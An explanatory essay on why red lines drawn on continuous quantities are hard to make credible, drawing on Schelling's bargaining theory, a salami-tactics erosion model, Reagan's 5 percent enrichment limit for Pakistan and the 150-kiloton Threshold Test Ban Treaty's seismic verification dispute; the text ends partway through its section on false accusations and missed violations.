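# Red lines on continuous quantities and why they are hard to make credible

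## What a red line is and why a smooth quantity weakens it

A red line is a limit that one party (the enforcer) announces or implies, backed by a threat to punish another party (the target) for crossing it. Governments draw red lines against invasions, weapons programmes and atrocities, and in the last few years regulators and AI companies have begun to draw similar ones around artificial intelligence. The phrase has had this meaning only since about the 1970s; before that, people spoke of a line in the sand.

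Many of the things enforcers want to limit are continuous quantities, meaning they can increase by arbitrarily small steps. The standard example is uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent of the fissile isotope uranium-235, the fuel of most power reactors contains about 3 to 5 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent, but an enrichment plant can stop at any level in between. The range of a missile, the yield of a test explosion and the computing power used to train an AI model are also continuous. An enforcer who wants to limit one of these has to pick a number, even though a slightly higher or lower one would work almost as well. Most of the difficulty in making the limit credible arises because both sides know this.

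### The parts of a red line

A working red line has four parts: a demand, a threat to back it, a promise not to punish a target that stays behind the line, and a way for the enforcer to see who crosses.

Demands are often vaguer than they sound. Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, note that every American president since George W. Bush had kept all options open to prevent an Iranian bomb. For most of that time, nobody in Washington had to think very concretely about which Iranian advance would trigger force, because Iran was many months or years away from having the material for a bomb. In 2021 an American envoy warned that the United States would not sit idle if the programme came "too close for comfort", but that phrase hardly defines a red line.

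The threat gets most of the attention because carrying it out usually hurts the enforcer too. Air strikes can start a war, and sanctions reduce the enforcer's own trade. The American economist Thomas Schelling discussed such threats in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). They commit a country to something it might prefer not to do when the time comes. Such a threat can still work if the target believes it, but a declaration alone is seldom convincing, so leaders also stake their reputation abroad or their standing at home on carrying it out.

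A red line also implies a promise not to punish a target that complies, and this promise is easier to forget than the threat. A target that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) thinks that neglecting this point helps explain why American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts. In American national security strategy documents since 1987, Pauly counted about thirteen threats for every assurance. Pauly also describes an "assurance dilemma", in which anything the enforcer does to make its threat more believable makes its promise less believable. The target may have other reasons to doubt the promise. It may face several demands backed by the same punishment, or several enforcers who can each punish on their own, or it may fear that complying will reveal past misdeeds and invite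 new threats. A smooth quantity probably makes the promise even harder to believe, because a target that accepts a limit of 5 percent has to wonder what would stop the enforcer from demanding 4 percent next year.

Schelling (1980, first published 1960) noted in *The Strategy of Conflict* that parties often have to base their agreement on something they can observe, even when they care about something else. A firm pays a salesman by his sales because it cannot measure his effort. Similarly, an enforcer that cares about nuclear bombs measures uranium enrichment levels as a stand-in.

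### Deterrence and compellence

A threat can aim to keep the target from starting something, which is deterrence, or to make it stop or undo something it has already begun. Schelling calls the second kind "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*. He illustrates the difference with a car parked across a road. Its driver can wait, and whoever is coming must decide whether to collide. An oncoming driver who wants the road cleared has a harder task, because he must be going too fast to stop while still leaving the parked driver just enough time to move.

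Compellence therefore needs a deadline, because without one the target can keep putting off its withdrawal. It also needs an amount. "Stop where you are" is clear enough, but "Go back", as Schelling put it, leads to "How far?", and on a smooth quantity that question has no obvious answer. Suppose an enforcer has tolerated enrichment up to 5 percent and the target is now at 20. The enforcer could demand a return to 5, a return to zero, or a halt at 20, and the target can treat any of these as an opening bid.

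An enforcer that fails to deter a small step then has to compel the other side to reverse it, which is harder because the new level is now the status quo. By Pauly's figures, even the stronger side in a dispute has succeeded in compelling its opponent only 36 percent of the time.

### Why "none" is easier to hold than "some"

Schelling's explanation for why numbers make weak limits comes from his work on tacit bargaining, in which two sides have to settle on a limit without being able to discuss it fully or trust what they hear. Each side will accept a limit only if it expects the other to accept it, and each knows that the other is reasoning in the same way. According to Schelling, their expectations tend to meet at points that differ in kind from the points around them, such as a river, a coastline, an even split, or zero. These points are salient, meaning that both sides see them as obvious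 places to stop.

Poison gas in the Second World War is his best-known example. Armies on both sides largely refrained from using it, mostly without any formal agreement. Other rules were conceivable, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and some of these might have been fairer to one side or the other. But any rule that allows some gas raises the questions of how much, where and when, which a rule of "no gas" avoids.

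The same reasoning explains why a small concession can weaken a bargainer's position more than a large one. A bargainer who has demanded 60 percent and comes down to 50 can hold firm there. If he comes down to 49, the other side will assume that he will keep conceding. Schelling compares this with giving up drink or cigarettes, where more people manage to quit altogether than to keep to a small daily ration, because a person who has had "just one little drink" has no particular reason to stop at one.

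Schelling also proposed a test in which a number of people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in whatever detail they like, and win a prize only if they all write the same thing. He predicted that anyone who wrote down a particular size of bomb or class of target would match few others, if any. The test gives a way to check whether a limit is "obvious". It does not prove that only simple limits are stable, since governments can talk to each other and sign treaties, and Schelling did not offer it as proof.

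### Four ways a line can be weak

A target can get past a red line without openly defying it. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, treats a crisis as a contest between a challenger who looks for gaps and an enforcer who tries to close them. The challenger usually attempts a fait accompli, making a change without asking and leaving the enforcer to accept or reverse it. Altman's theory focuses on four weaknesses that invite such moves: a line can be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

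Take two invented countries on one river, where the downstream country wants to limit how much water its neighbour takes.

- It forbids taking more than 37 percent of the flow. This line is arbitrary, because nothing happens at 37 percent that does not also happen at 36 or 38.
- It forbids "large" dams. This line is imprecise, because the two countries can disagree in good faith about a dam twenty metres high.
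- It forbids dams of any size, and the upstream country digs canals that divert the same water. The line was incomplete, because it left open another way to the same end.
- It limits how much groundwater the neighbour may pump from wells deep inside its own territory, where nobody from downstream can read a meter. This line is unverifiable.

Continuity directly causes only arbitrariness. Using a number reduces imprecision, since "37 percent" is much clearer than "large". Incompleteness depends on how many routes lead to the same harm, so a ban on a single yes-or-no act can be just as incomplete. Many absolute bans are hard to verify too, but a limit partway along a scale adds another difficulty, because the enforcer must tell 37 percent from 39 and its instruments may not be good enough.

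Altman tested the theory on the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949, the Cuban missile crisis, and a list of all the land that states have seized by fait accompli since 1918. Two-thirds of those seizures targeted a gray area, either an unclear border or an island lying awkwardly between two countries. That is a high share, given how little land fits either description. But this evidence is about territory, so applying it to percentages and ranges requires an argument by analogy.

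### How small steps wear a line away

Erosion is the loss of a red line's force through crossings that are each too small to be worth punishing. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling illustrates it with a child whose parents have told him not to go into the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, stands up, wades without going deeper, then goes a little deeper, and before long his parents are shouting at him not to swim out of sight. Between states, this is called salami tactics, which Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, defines as repeated, limited faits accomplis by which a state gains influence at a rival's expense without provoking major retaliation.

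In a simple model, the target's project would do the enforcer 100 units of harm in 20 steps of 5 units each. Enforcement does the enforcer 30 units of harm, no matter when it happens. It prevents all later steps but does not undo earlier ones.

An enforcer who considers only the next step never acts, because it would lose 30 by acting to prevent a loss of 5. But the whole project causes a loss of 100, so the enforcer would have lost much less by stopping it at the outset.

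It seems that an enforcer with some foresight should escape this. It may not. Let p be the chance that the target, having taken its next step, stops of its own accord. An enforcer that waits for one more step suffers 5 for certain, and then, with probability 1 − p, still has to pay 30. Waiting is cheaper than acting now when

5 + 30(1 − p) < 30,

which is true whenever p is greater than 1/6. Say the enforcer puts p at 1/5. Waiting then costs 29 on average and acting costs 30, so it waits. The target takes the step and carries on. If p still looks like 1/5, the sum comes out the same, and the enforcer waits again. It never acts, although at every stage it fully intends to act one step later. After the fourteenth step only 30 units of harm remain, as much as enforcement costs, and from the fifteenth on punishment would not pay even if the enforcer were certain that the target would go all the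 way.

Now suppose the same harm comes in one jump and the enforcer sees it coming. It can accept a loss of 30 to prevent a loss of 100. Waiting means losing 100 at once, and no hope about the target's later conduct can make up for that. In general, with steps of size h, waiting looks like the smaller loss when p is greater than h/30.

| Size of each step | Steps to reach 100 | Waiting looks cheaper if p exceeds |
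|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3 percent |
| 5 | 20 | 17 percent |
| 10 | 10 | 33 percent |
| 20 | 5 | 67 percent |
| 100 | 1 | never |

A continuous quantity lets the target choose the size of its steps. But if it cuts them to a fifth of their size and the chance that it will stop after each one also falls to a fifth, it has gained nothing. Smaller steps help the target only where each one brings a new reason to hope it will stop, such as a new round of talks or an election that might change its government.

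The enforcer in this model is also acting reasonably given its beliefs. If p is 1/5 at every step, never acting leads to an average loss of a little under 25, which is less than 30. The disaster happens when the target never meant to stop and the enforcer keeps believing that it might. An enforcer that learned from experience would do better. Suppose it initially thinks the target is equally likely to be modest, with a 40 percent chance of stopping after each step, or determined, with no chance of stopping, so that p is still 1/5 at the start. After one step with no stop, the odds are five to three that the target is determined, p has fallen to 15 percent, and the enforcer acts.

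A target that wants to go on slicing therefore has to keep its rival hoping that it will stop, and much of what such targets do fits that description. Maass expects salami tactics to appeal to a state under five conditions. One is that the state can keep its rival's fear of further gains low, by presenting its aims as limited and legitimate or by blaming a move on private citizens or a lost patrol. The others are that retaliation would bring heavy losses, that the rival could not easily reverse the change, that the change takes few resources to make, and that more gains lie ahead. Maass finds all five in the American annexation of Florida in the 1810s and in Russia's moves into Georgia and Ukraine. Even so, full campaigns of this kind seem to be uncommon, at least over land. Since 1918 only a handful of states have taken territory from the same neighbour slice after slice in peacetime.

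Advancing in small steps works best, as Schelling remarked, when the retaliation comes only "in the large economy size". If the enforcer can divide its punishment as finely as the target divides its advance, it can meet each small step with a small penalty. In the model, an enforcer that lost 1.5 by penalising each step would lose 30 over the whole project, but each penalty would prevent a loss of 5, provided that small penalties do stop small steps. For this reason Schelling warned against defining a transgression by a critical amount when the harm builds up by degrees. He suggested that a man who means to kick a dog should face a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. When the punishment can't be divided, *The Art of Commitment* offers a rougher remedy, which is for the enforcer to react unpredictably to small trespasses some of the time, making all of them less inviting.

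### The self-torturer

"The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990), by the philosopher Warren Quinn, describes a closely related problem. A man wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000, and the difference between adjacent settings is too small for him to feel. Each week he may turn the dial up by one and collect $10,000, but he may never turn it back. Each turn looks like a good trade, yet near the top of the dial he is in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to go back to zero.

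Quinn answered that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and then keep to it. When he gets there, the next turn will look as harmless as all the others did, and a person who reconsiders each week on the merits will take it and eventually reach the top of the dial. But the man knew beforehand that the next turn would look harmless, so he has learned nothing new and has no good reason to drop the plan. The plan requires him to pass up a trade that he would prefer to make, and not every philosopher accepts that this can be rational.

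The enforcer's case differs in that it can feel every step. It is misled by hope and by the fact that punishment comes in one large piece. But a plan adopted in advance helps it in the same way. Suppose it plans to tolerate three steps and punish the fourth, whatever p seems to be by then. A target that believes this stops after three, and the enforcer has lost 15. If the target takes the fourth step anyway, the enforcer loses 50 in all from the four steps and the enforcement, which is still half of what it would have lost to erosion.

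Two difficulties remain. First, the enforcer has to convince a target that has good reason to suspect a last-minute change of mind, while Quinn's self-torturer has to convince only himself. Second, nothing distinguishes the third step from the second or the fourth. The self-torturer can live with an arbitrary stopping point because, unlike the enforcer, he has nobody pushing him past it.

### Can an arbitrary line hold anyway?

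A limit on a smooth quantity can still hold, and Schelling himself gave the best statement of this objection. He argued that a limit gets its authority from the two sides' expectations, not from whatever those expectations have fastened on. The ground a hundred miles north of a border, for example, is much like the ground a hundred miles south. In Korea, a parallel of latitude became a powerful focus for the stalemate even though it had no physical existence. Nuclear weapons are the most telling case because explosive power is itself a smooth quantity. By the time Schelling wrote, the smallest nuclear weapons overlapped in power with the largest conventional ones, but the distinction between the two classes held because people believed in it and believed that others did.

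If shared expectations make a limit hold, then a number can serve as well as a river once both sides expect it. Writing the number down helps. Schelling's argument for "none" is strongest where the parties cannot speak freely. He accepted that in explicit bargains where performance is a matter of degree, the parties may have to name an arbitrary limit and treat it as the test.

This seems right, but it leaves open where the expectation comes from and how easily violations weaken it. The ban on nuclear use was backed by years of abstention, yet Schelling thought a single use in war might destroy most of its force. The ban also covered a class of weapons that everyone could identify. A 5 percent limit starts with neither advantage. If the target goes to 6 percent unpunished, the two sides have no obvious next limit to settle on, and the target has reason to think 7 percent might go unpunished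 too. An enforcer who chooses a number therefore has to create the expectation, either by getting the target to agree to the figure in writing or by responding to the first few crossings while they are still small.

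## Pakistan and the 5 percent enrichment limit, 1984 to 1998

In September 1984 President Ronald Reagan asked General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler, not to enrich uranium above 5 percent. By mid-1986 the head of the American arms control agency was telling the White House that Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for at least one bomb, yet the United States kept sending aid until October 1990. This is the simplest case of a numerical limit that failed, but understanding why it failed requires some knowledge of how enrichment works.

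### Why 5 percent is most of the way to 90

Nearly all natural uranium is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier than the fissile uranium-235 but chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate the two by weight. Pakistan's plant at Kahuta used gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards and leave the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade, in which each stage passes richer gas to the next. The same kind of machine can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

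Engineers measure the effort in units of separative work. They start by giving a "value" to each kilogram of uranium in which a fraction x is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

This value is zero for an even mixture and rises as the uranium gets closer to being purely one isotope or the other. A plant that splits F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste does an amount of work equal to the value it adds:

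S = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes 218 kilograms of natural uranium (0.711 percent uranium-235) and 193 units of separative work, if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. The table describes a plant that stops partway, stores its product, and finishes enriching it later with the same waste level. Three of the levels (3.67, 20 and 60 percent) matter for Iran's programme.

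| Enrichment level (percent) | Kilograms needed to make 1 kg at 90 percent | Units of work still to do | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711 (natural) | 218 | 193 | 0 percent |
| 3.67 | 26.6 | 69 | 64 percent |
| 5 | 19.1 | 56 | 71 percent |
| 20 | 4.6 | 18 | 90 percent |
| 60 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 98 percent |
| 90 | 1 | 0 | 100 percent |

Assuming 0.2 percent in the waste instead of 0.3 changes these shares by less than two points.

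Most of the effort in enrichment goes into removing uranium-238, and most of that happens early, so a plant that has reached 5 percent is much closer to 90 percent than it looks on the percentage scale. Of the 217 kilograms of waste the plant will eventually discard, it has discarded 199 by the time the uranium reaches 5 percent. Going from 60 to 90 percent takes about 2 percent of the work, though it covers a third of the scale.

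The share also rises smoothly, from 66 percent at 4 percent enrichment to 71 percent at 5 percent and 75 percent at 6 percent. The 20 percent boundary between "low" and "highly" enriched uranium is a convention, and the work does not change abruptly there either. Reagan's figure had a rationale, since ordinary power reactors need uranium enriched to no more than about 5 percent, but a limit of 4 or 6 percent would have served nearly as well.

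### What Reagan asked and what Zia promised

The United States sent aid through Pakistan to the Afghan rebels fighting Soviet troops. Pakistan was also building a nuclear bomb, and American law barred aid to countries that enriched uranium to build one. President Carter had suspended aid to Pakistan for this reason in 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Reagan persuaded Congress to waive the law for Pakistan.

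Reagan first set out red lines in person when Zia visited Washington in December 1982. American diplomats put them in writing in May 1984, stating that the United States "would be obligated to terminate security assistance" if Pakistan assembled or tested a nuclear device, passed on the technology for one, violated international safeguards, or extracted plutonium from spent fuel outside those safeguards. All of these red lines concerned acts rather than numerical limits, and none covered enrichment.

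That summer, Zia told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 percent, according to the declassified records that the historian William Burr compiled in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (2015). A Pakistani paper on the subject left the figure out, so American officials wanted it in writing, but they disagreed about how explicit the accompanying threat should be. The Pentagon preferred to warn of "the gravest impact", while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to state that aid would end. The agency's director, Kenneth Adelman, told Reagan that vaguer language might lead Zia to expect aid to continue even while he was in effect stockpiling weapons.

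In his letter of 12 September, Reagan thanked Zia for the assurance (The Express Tribune, 2015). He added that enrichment above 5 percent would have "the same significance" as the acts they had discussed in 1982, and "the same implications for our security program and relationship". Reagan did not say outright that Pakistan would lose the aid, though anyone who remembered the paper of May 1984 could infer it. In his November reply, Zia denied any intention of making a bomb and did not address the 5 percent limit.

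Even American officials got the 5 percent figure wrong. National Security Council staff called it 3 percent in a briefing that month, and Michael Armacost, the third-ranking official at the State Department, thought the United States was "in good shape with the earlier 3% commitment". They would probably not have misremembered a ban on nuclear tests in this way, because it has no number to confuse.

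Some officials wanted a tougher letter, or a delay in supplying air defence missiles. In March 1985 the administration notified Congress that it would send Pakistan 500 of them.

### The crossing, and why Washington let it pass

American intelligence had concluded by April 1986 that Pakistan was over the limit. That month American officials confronted Zia with the evidence, and he denied it. In June Adelman told the White House in *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1986) that Pakistan had violated its pledge, was continuing production, and had enough highly enriched uranium for "one or more nuclear devices". A month later Pakistan's prime minister, Mohammad Khan Junejo, came to Washington and publicly reaffirmed the 5 percent commitment. In August 1987 Armacost told Zia that enrichment at Kahuta had gone above 90 percent.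 Zia laughed this off and said the Americans would have to accept his word.

The documents make clear that the United States did not act because officials feared the consequences of cutting off Pakistan. In August 1984 senior officials saw a "stark choice" between tolerating Pakistan's programme and ending the security relationship, both of which they regarded as serious defeats. They also thought Pakistan might get the bomb anyway. A year later the CIA predicted that if Washington cut aid, Zia would do less for the Afghan rebels and speed up the nuclear work. Even Adelman, who pressed hardest for enforcement, assumed in 1986 that the United States "would not want to terminate aid" because of Afghanistan. He hoped Zia would give way before it came to that.

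Several people proposed smaller penalties. Adelman suggested suspending military sales while the administration reviewed its policy. After a Pakistani agent, Arshad Pervez, was caught trying to buy special steel for centrifuges in 1987, Representative James Leach argued for a partial cut in aid because a law requiring a total cutoff made a waiver "virtually inevitable". Norman Wulf, a colleague of Adelman's, proposed withholding radar aircraft until Pakistan reduced its enrichment, and an unknown reader wrote "NO" beside the proposal. These episodes appear in the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013).

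In January 1988 Reagan waived both the enrichment law and a newer law against nuclear smuggling. The White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988) gave the "strategic interests of the United States" as one reason and claimed that Pakistan still honoured "crucial nonproliferation criteria". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Agrees to Continued Aid to Pakistan*, the decision released $480 million.

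### From a percentage to a bomb

Congress meanwhile had set a different test. In March 1984 a Senate committee considered a proposal to bar military sales unless the president certified that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear device. Three weeks later the committee replaced it with a weaker version, as Senator Larry Pressler recalls in an extract from his memoir published by Penguin. The Pressler Amendment, which became law in 1985, required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk that it would get one. Pakistan was already developing a bomb, which takes years, so testing only for possession put the limit close to the end of the process.

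Possession was also open to argument, though it sounds like a yes-or-no matter. Adelman pointed out in 1986 that the government had defined it to include having all the parts needed to assemble a device quickly. By that definition, he could not see how his agency could support the next certificate. A month later, the State Department assessed that Pakistan did not possess a device, although Kahuta at full capacity could make material for several a year.

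That October, Reagan certified both points in a single sentence of the *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (1986). He repeated the sentence in new memorandums in December 1987, on the day a jury convicted Pervez, and in November 1988. President George H. W. Bush used it again in his memorandum of October 1989.

In October 1990 Bush did not certify, and aid stopped. Pakistan had ordered 28 F-16 fighters that the United States could no longer deliver, and Pressler (1995) told the Senate that they were still undelivered.

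The line against testing lasted longest. Pakistan exploded its first nuclear devices in May 1998, about two weeks after India's tests, and the United States imposed sanctions on both countries. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* describes these sanctions, which included a ban on American bank loans, restrictions on exports and opposition to international lending. By 14 July a new law had exempted the financing of food and farm exports for a year, which reduced the cost of the sanctions to American farmers.

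### Did the number fail because it was arbitrary?

American officials accused Pakistan of making bomb material, which is far past any limit that anyone might have drawn near 5 percent. The declassified record, which is incomplete, shows no gradual move to 6 percent and then 8, and no debate in Washington over whether such small overruns were worth a quarrel, so the limit's arbitrariness does not seem to explain its failure. Zia denied the accusation entirely and never argued that a little more than 5 percent was harmless. Because Pakistan refused independent inspection, the Americans had only secret intelligence to contradict him. They believed that intelligence but argued about the consequences of acting on it.

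The rival explanation is that Washington would not have enforced any line while it needed Pakistan. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* supports this, describing an administration that put the Afghan war first and tolerated a good deal from Pakistan as long as nothing embarrassed the president in public. The possession test is further evidence, because it contained no number and presidents still certified year after year with less and less basis for doing so. In terms of the erosion model, enforcement would probably have done Washington more harm than it expected from the entire project, so the size of the steps hardly matters.

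The 1990 cutoff fits this explanation fairly well, since it came once Pakistan was less useful, but the timing is not perfect. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and Bush certified Pakistan eight months later, when the United States was still backing the rebels against the government the Soviets had left behind. Some senior officials later said that decisive evidence about Pakistan's weapons had arrived only in July 1990. It is hard to say how much the reduced need for Pakistan and the stronger evidence against it each contributed to the cutoff.

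The arbitrariness explanation still has some support. The United States finally punished Pakistan over possession of a nuclear device rather than over the 5 percent limit. Part of the difference was legal. Reagan had set the limit in a secret letter and could ignore a breach by doing nothing. Under the Pressler Amendment, doing nothing stopped the aid, so a president who wanted it to continue had to sign a statement that was becoming harder to believe. But Congress could write "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" into law without having to defend a figure, and once Pakistan had passed 5 percent there was no obvious next figure. Pakistan's long wait before its first test also suggests that a clear yes-or-no line holds better than a number. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a test is hard to hide, and American weapons experts thought in 1985 that Pakistan could have "high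 confidence" in its design without one, so it may have lost little by waiting.

On balance, the war in Afghanistan explains most of the limit's failure, and the choice of a number made a bad position slightly worse. A ban on all enrichment would probably have worked no better in 1986.

Adelman had predicted that Zia, if forced to choose, would stop making highly enriched uranium, partly because he already had some. Zia died in 1988 without facing that choice, but his successors faced it. After the aid cutoff, Pakistani officials told an American envoy in Islamabad that they had stopped producing the material, according to a British document summarised in *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023). If that was true, losing the aid had stopped production, which six years of warnings had failed to do. But by then Washington also wanted Pakistan to destroy its finished bomb cores, and the officials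 said domestic politics made this impossible.

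## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests and the problem of measurement

American officials had little doubt that Pakistan was far past 5 percent. A different enforcement problem arises when the target stays close to the limit. Every measurement has some error, so the enforcer may be unable to tell which side of the line the target is on. This happened with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons with yields above 150 kilotons. A kiloton is roughly the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

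Diplomats wrote the treaty in Moscow in 1974, in five weeks. They left the limit blank for the two leaders to fill in, as the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev (2007) recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76*. The American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 on arriving in Moscow. Overnight his party learned that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150, so the Americans raised their figure before the Soviets had answered. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, 150 was probably chosen because it would hardly disturb the American weapons programme. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July. Both governments observed the limit from 1976, although the treaty did not enter into force until 1990.

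### Estimating yield from seismic waves

An underground explosion sends waves through the earth, which seismic stations thousands of kilometres away can record. In the 1970s American analysts relied on P waves, which travel through the earth's interior much as sound travels through air. From the largest swing in the recording, A, and the length of one cycle, T, they calculated a magnitude:

m = log(A/T) + C

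Here C corrects for distance. They then worked out the yield Y, in kilotons, from a second formula:

m = a + b log Y

The constants a and b came from explosions of known yield, which were American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

The rock deep under Nevada is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the seismic wave's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and transmits the wave well. An explosion at Semipalatinsk therefore registers about 0.3 to 0.4 units of magnitude higher than one of the same size in Nevada, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress.

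That difference is large because magnitude is a logarithmic scale. The American government classified the constants it used, but b is about 0.8 in published work. A gap of 0.35 multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(0.35/0.8), or about 2.7, so a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of 410. The United States had already made this mistake with its own explosion in 1965, when it set off 80 kilotons on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300.

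Analysts could subtract a correction from Soviet magnitudes, but they were unsure how large it should be. In 1977 scientific reviewers for the Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests agreed that a correction was necessary. Van der Vink and Paine report that the reviewers recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet yields. With the figures above, half the correction would still make a 150-kiloton test look like one of about 250 kilotons. The government increased the correction several times over the next decade.

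The treaty included a better solution, in which each side would give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct part of its test sites, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But this exchange depended on ratification, which the Senate delayed partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately. The exchange did not take place until June 1988.

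The negotiators also knew that a device can explode with more force than its designers expect, so the two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. They did not say how big a slight breach could be, or how a foreign observer would know that it was unintended. The understanding covered only real breaches, so it did not protect a country whose test stayed within the limit but appeared to exceed it.

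### The accusations and the evidence

In January 1984 Reagan sent Congress a report on seven issues of Soviet compliance with arms control commitments, including the test limit. His *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* later called these "violations or probable violations". An American letter to the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said the Soviets "have likely violated" the treaty (Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, 1985). In 1988 the administration was still calling a number of Soviet tests a "likely violation".

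The case that the Soviet Union had exceeded the limit rested on two observations. Several Soviet tests had produced much larger P waves than American tests of 150 kilotons, and the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk had grown markedly about two years after the signing. Geology could explain the larger P waves. On the second point, the Office of Technology Assessment noted that Soviet testing had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviets might have moved their larger tests from the Arctic to Semipalatinsk.

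Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about 10 had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many came out above the limit. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues calculated that the six largest explosions at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986 averaged 150 kilotons, with individual estimates from 140 to 161. This is roughly the pattern to expect from a country that tests up to the limit but not over it.

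Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, also found the Soviet tests consistent with a 150-kiloton limit, though it had no obvious reason to favour that conclusion. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, likewise attributed the accusations to a failure to allow for geology.

Some Soviet tests may still have been illegal. Edward Ifft, an American negotiator, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that scientists could not refute charges of Soviet violations because the data could support estimates above or below 150 kilotons. As far as he knows, it is still unclear whether the Soviets ever exceeded the limit.

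The administration, however, treated this uncertainty as evidence of Soviet violations. In June 1988 William Burns, then head of the arms control agency, told a House committee that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. Van der Vink and Paine report that he gave this as the administration's reason for calling Soviet violations likely. By that reasoning, an enforcer's poor instruments are grounds for accusing the target.

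### How the dispute ended

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the wave's speed gives the yield. The administration expected this to be accurate to a factor of 1.3, meaning that in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield would lie between the estimate divided by 1.3 and the estimate multiplied by 1.3. The usual figure for seismic estimates was a factor of two.

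The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismology could match CORRTEX if the Americans calibrated the Soviet site. In 1974 Washington had accepted a factor of two as good enough, and a factor of 1.3 seems to have become the requirement only once a system could achieve it. Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials promoted CORRTEX to delay a complete test ban, since it cannot detect secret explosions. They are hardly neutral, because Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and van der Vink had directed the congressional study. But they quote a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that some people in the government regarded the limitations of CORRTEX "as virtues".

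The two countries tried out both methods that year. On 17 August Soviet scientists monitored an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September Americans monitored a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. In Nevada, according to press reports, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while Soviet seismic stations gave 140. American officials insisted that the test was legal, though they had made less allowance for error when Soviet tests read slightly high. The American test may well have been legal, because a 150-kiloton explosion could easily read as 163 on a system accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

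In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used existing curves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion from its seismic waves. The on-site measurements were very close to this. It was only one explosion, but it tested the same kind of estimate that had pointed to Soviet compliance.

In February 1990 the Bush administration softened the charge, writing only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. A protocol signed in June allowed each side to measure the yield of the other's tests on site if they were above 50 kilotons, and to inspect those above 35. It also gave each side data from three seismic stations in the other's country. The treaty entered into force that December.

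Better relations between the two governments probably did as much as better instruments to end the dispute. Less was also at stake than the accusations implied, because both sides had been free to test large warheads until 1976 and needed high yields less as their missiles became more accurate. Neither side had a strong reason to exceed 150 kilotons, which may help explain why the limit lasted even though the number was arbitrary.

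### False accusations and missed violations

Suppose that estimates are good to a factor of two and that the errors are random, with no bias. The logarithm of the reading then follows a normal distribution around the logarithm of the true yield, with a standard deviation of ln 2/1.96, or 0.354. If the enforcer accuses only when a reading exceeds L, a test of true yield Y escapes with probability

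Φ(ln(L/Y)/0.354)

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For a 250-kiloton test and an accusation line of 300, ln(300/250) is 0.182, which is 0.52 standard deviations, and the test escapes about 70 percent of the time.

| Accuse when the reading exceeds | Legal test of 150 kilotons accused | Illegal test of 250 kilotons missed | Illegal test of 300 kilotons missed |
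|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 percent | 7 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 200 | 21 percent | 26 percent | 13 percent |
| 250 | 7 percent | 50 percent | 30 percent |
| 300 | 2.5 percent | 70 percent | 50 percent |

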